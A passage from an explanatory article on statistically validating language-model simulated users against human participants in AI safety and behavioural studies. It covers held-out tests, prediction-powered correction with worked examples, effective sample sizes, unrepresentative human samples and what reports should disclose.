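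Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies on WildChat and compared the result with published scores from Petri, the auditing tool that simulates its users. The two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. Simulated conversations may therefore be good enough to rank models on overall behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious ones.

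### Running the test and comparing results

People and simulators should get the same tasks and instructions, and use the same version of the system. Zhou and colleagues did this with 31 simulators, and a smaller study should still include several. Seshadri and colleagues found that the error varied with task difficulty and between groups of people, so the tasks should range from easy to hard, and the study should include enough people from each important group to measure the error for that group separately.

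The researchers then have to compare levels, effects, rankings and individual predictions separately. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) show why in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, with two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They trained four language models on data from a fifth of each experiment's participants and tested them on another three fifths. They also compared the models with forecasts anyone could make without a language model. These are the Swedish results.

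| Comparison | Trained language models | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Levels: vaccination rate in each group | 83% within sampling error | The training participants' own rates: 83% |
| Effects of the treatments | Typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points | Forecasting no effect: 2.3 points |
| Individual decisions | Squared error 15% to 17% lower than from predicting the group's rate for everyone | A regression on four questions about vaccines: 17% lower |

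The simulated vaccination levels closely matched the real ones, but checking only the levels would have missed an error in the treatment effects. The most effective treatment, a payment of 200 Swedish kronor, raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, while the models estimated an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points. They had mostly reproduced the pattern in their training data, including its random errors.

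The predicted effects were also hard to judge because the human results were noisy. Sampling error alone could have produced a typical error of up to 3.5 points, so an excellent simulator could have scored about the same as one with no information about the treatments. To validate predicted effects, researchers need a human study large enough to tell two such simulators apart.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested models on answers to the American General Social Survey and found that prompt changes that help a model predict individuals' answers can worsen its match to the overall distribution of answers. A developer who wants to know how many users would object to a reply therefore shouldn't choose a prompt by how often the model predicts individuals' answers correctly.

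### Held-out tasks and repeat tests

Researchers who adjust a prompt until the simulator matches 100 people have learned little about how well it will match the next 100. They should choose the simulator using one set of tasks and measure its error on another.

The second set has to differ enough from the first. In Ghana, Batistoni and colleagues' models learned which villages had high vaccination rates, because the prompts named the villages, but this helped very little in other villages. Randomly splitting participants from the same villages would have made the models look much better than they were. An airline should likewise hold out whole kinds of task, such as group bookings, if it plans to use the simulator on kinds it hasn't tested.

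If the airline can list every task it cares about, a random sample is enough. The airline has people do the sampled tasks, then uses half of those tasks to choose a simulator and the other half to test it. Hullman and colleagues point out that the measured error then applies to the whole list, even if the model memorized some of the tasks during training.

The test results can also go out of date. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) warns that a company can update a model without notice, which may invalidate earlier results. Rerunning a few old tasks on the simulator every week is an easy way to notice a change.

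If the airline replaces only the simulator, it can test the new one against its existing records of people talking to the same agent. If it replaces the agent, it needs new conversations with people, because the customers in the old records were responding to the old agent's messages. Ratings of fixed answers are easier to reuse, although people's standards may change over the years.

### Two ways to justify using a simulation

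After testing a simulator against people, a researcher can either argue that the simulation is close enough to use alone or correct its results with the human data. Hullman and colleagues call the first strategy "heuristic" and the second "statistical calibration."

Researchers using the heuristic strategy treat good agreement in one study as a reason to trust the simulator in the next. This requires that the validation tasks, and others like them, weren't in the model's training data, because otherwise the simulator may do worse on new tasks. (The random sample from a complete list is a way around this problem.) It also requires that the simulator's errors don't distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

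High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. Suppose a warning raises the share of people who check an AI system's answer from 40% to 50%, and a simulator predicts 90% of people correctly both with and without the warning. If all its mistakes without the warning are predicting that people who check won't, and all its mistakes with the warning are predicting that people who don't check will, it will predict shares of 30% and 60%. The estimated effect will be 30 percentage points, three times the real one. Hullman and colleagues cite a less extreme simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate about 30% off, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

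A researcher would need a new study's human results to show that the errors do no harm in it, but the simulation was supposed to replace those results. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend the heuristic strategy only for exploratory work. The same limit seems right for safety claims, unless the tolerable error is larger than any the simulator could plausibly produce.

### Deriving the correction

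Statistical calibration starts from an identity. For any set of cases,

average human answer = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

The equation holds however bad the simulator is, because the simulated answers cancel. The first term on the right is easy to estimate because it needs no people. Estimating the second requires people and the simulator to answer the same cases, but a fairly small sample may be enough if the differences between their answers don't vary much.

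The general method is called prediction-powered inference. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply it to studies that combine people with simulated respondents, treating people's answers as the standard and simulated ones as extra data that may be informative. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s that combined a human sample with a model's predictions.

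Suppose a developer has 5,200 chatbot replies and wants to know how harmful users would find them. A simulated respondent gives every reply a harm score from 0 to 3, averaged over several questions. The developer also picks 200 replies at random and has a different user score each one the same way.

On the 5,000 replies without a human score, the simulated scores average 0.60. On the 200 shared replies, users average 0.44 and the simulator 0.58. The simulator is therefore 0.14 too high on the shared replies, and the corrected estimate is

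0.60 + (0.44 − 0.58) = 0.46

This is slightly above the users' own average of 0.44. The simulator scored the 200 shared replies lower than the other 5,000, which suggests that the random sample happened to contain slightly milder replies.

The estimate has two sources of random error, one for each term. If N is the number of replies with only a simulated score and n the number with both,

variance of the estimate = (variance of simulated scores) / N + (variance of the differences) / n

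Suppose human and simulated scores both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and let ρ be the correlation between them on the same reply. The variance of the differences is then 0.25 + 0.25 − 2ρ × 0.25, or 0.5 × (1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is

√(0.25/5,000 + 0.5 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.023

The 200 users alone would give a standard error of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, so the simulator has made them as informative as about 455 users. But with a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.045, which is larger than it would be without the simulator. The correction still removes the simulator's bias on average, but it adds more noise than it removes. In this example, the simulated scores help only if the correlation is above 0.52.

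### Giving the simulator the right weight

A tuned version avoids most of this problem by giving the simulated scores less weight when they are less informative:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the 5,000 − simulated average on the 200)

With λ = 1, this is the same correction as before. With λ = 0, it ignores the simulator. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the value of λ that minimizes the variance in large samples. When human and simulated scores vary equally, it is

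λ = ρ / (1 + n/N)

That is 0.77 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.2. Substituting it into the variance gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people who would be equally informative without a simulator:

effective sample = n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

As the number of simulated scores grows, n/N approaches zero and the effective sample approaches n/(1 − ρ²).

| | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.2 |
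|---|---|---|
| Standard error, 200 people alone | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Standard error, plain correction | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Standard error, tuned correction | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Effective sample, tuned correction | 520 | 208 |
| Effective sample with unlimited simulated scores | 556 | 208 |

With the weaker simulator, 5,000 simulated scores are worth eight people, and another million would add less than one more.

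The tuned version can still give a worse result than using people alone, because the researcher has to estimate the correlation from the same small human sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated that for normally distributed scores, it improves on using people alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 with 200 people but 0.24 with 20. They also found that estimating λ and the average from the same people tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. The usual solution is to estimate λ on half of the people, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the minimum correlation to 0.10 for 200 people and 0.35 for 20.

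Repeated answers from one person cause a more serious problem, because ignoring the correlation between them makes the intervals far too narrow. If 20 users each scored ten replies, and scores from the same user had a correlation of 0.3, the 200 scores would be about as informative as one score from each of 54 users. Broska and Howes tested the effect of such clusters on data about politicians' appearances in television news. Standard 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time, while their adjusted intervals could restore this to 95%.

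### How much it helps in practice

So far, the gains in effective sample size have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the effective sample rose to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. A second team gained up to 14% in two large social surveys. Batistoni and colleagues gained up to 15% in Sweden, but an ordinary regression on four questionnaire items came within 3 percentage points of that in every group. In Ghana, no gain was distinguishable from zero.

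Better models should raise these figures, but people's own inconsistency sets a limit. Suppose that when users score the same reply twice, their two scores correlate at 0.6. Even a simulator that perfectly predicted each user's average score would then correlate at only √0.6, or about 0.77, with a single score. Correcting its results with 200 users could never give a more precise estimate than 200/(1 − 0.6) = 500 users would give alone. Yes-or-no answers can also limit the correlation. If 44% of users and 58% of simulated users call a reply harmful, it can't be above about 0.75.

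Researchers should also use the model's predicted probability, or average many simulated answers to the same case, rather than rely on a single simulated answer. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced each predicted probability of vaccination with a randomly drawn "yes" or "no", the average gain in Sweden fell from 10% to 2%.

The correction also works for effects if the researcher corrects the average in each condition and subtracts one from the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes free software that does this and also divides a budget between people and predictions. In its example, where the budget is $5,000, a person costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent, the best design has 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones, each simulated in both conditions. This design would be about as precise as a study of 1,900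 people alone. However, the example uses invented data with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77, well above what Broska and colleagues found, and even then 97% of the money goes to people.

A pilot study can show whether the simulator is worth including. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, simulated patients' results poorly predicted which scenarios people found hard. Correcting the simulation's results could have removed its 14-point exaggeration, but the study would probably have needed almost as many human participants.

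Choosing human participants more carefully can help more than adding simulated ones. In Ghana, Batistoni and colleagues concentrated the human data for the correction in 45 villages. They calculated that spreading the same number of people across all the villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%.

### When the 200 are the wrong people

No version of the correction can make up for a human sample that doesn't represent the target population. On average, the plain estimate is

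simulated average + (average of the people sampled − simulated average) = average of the people sampled

If the 200 scores in the example came from adult Prolific workers, the corrected estimate of 0.46 would apply to adult Prolific workers. Suppose the chatbot's actual users are teenagers, who would give the replies an average harm score of 0.70. The correction would then move the estimate further from the true value, from 0.60 to 0.46, with a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.50 for the stronger simulator.

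The same problem arises if the shared cases aren't a random sample. If the developer gave people only short replies because they are quicker to read, the correction would be based on the simulator's error on short replies but applied to long ones too. The simulator also has to be independent of the shared sample. If the developer adjusts its prompt to fit those 200 people, its errors on them will be unusually small, and the correction will be too small.

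Reweighting can help if the sample has too few teenagers, but not if it has none. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that combines reweighting with simulated answers and remains valid if either the model of who took part or the model of how people answer is correct.

### What a report should disclose

Many studies still identify their simulator only as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4", each of which covers several versions. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, lists 14 items that a panel of 80 experts agreed every study should report. These cover the model, settings, prompts, data, human checks, code and competing interests. The checklist makes it optional to report possible leaks from training data and comparisons with other models, but both are essential when a model stands in for people.

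*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also asks researchers to justify replacing people with a model and to report how well the two agree. For a safety study, a full report would include:

- the claim, the target population and the tolerable error, and whether the researchers fixed them before seeing the results
- who the people were, how they were recruited, whether they had a real need or played a role, and which users were missing
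- the exact versions of the simulator and the system under test, with dates, settings and any memory of earlier conversations
- the complete prompts, and every version tried before the final one, since Cummins showed how much such choices can change a result
- how the researchers chose the cases, which ones they held out, and whether any could have been in the training data
- separate results for levels, effects, rankings and individuals, next to a self-consistency baseline and a trivial forecast
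- the numbers of human and simulated answers, the correlation between them, and the human-only estimate beside the corrected one
- any answers or conversations that the researchers discarded, and why
- code, and transcripts where privacy allows
- funding from, or other ties to, companies that sell models or simulations

With the stronger simulator, the main result in the invented example could read: "We estimate that adult Prolific workers would give these replies an average harm score of 0.46 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.50). The estimate combines 200 human scores, which averaged 0.44, with 5,000 simulated ones. We have no data on users under 18."
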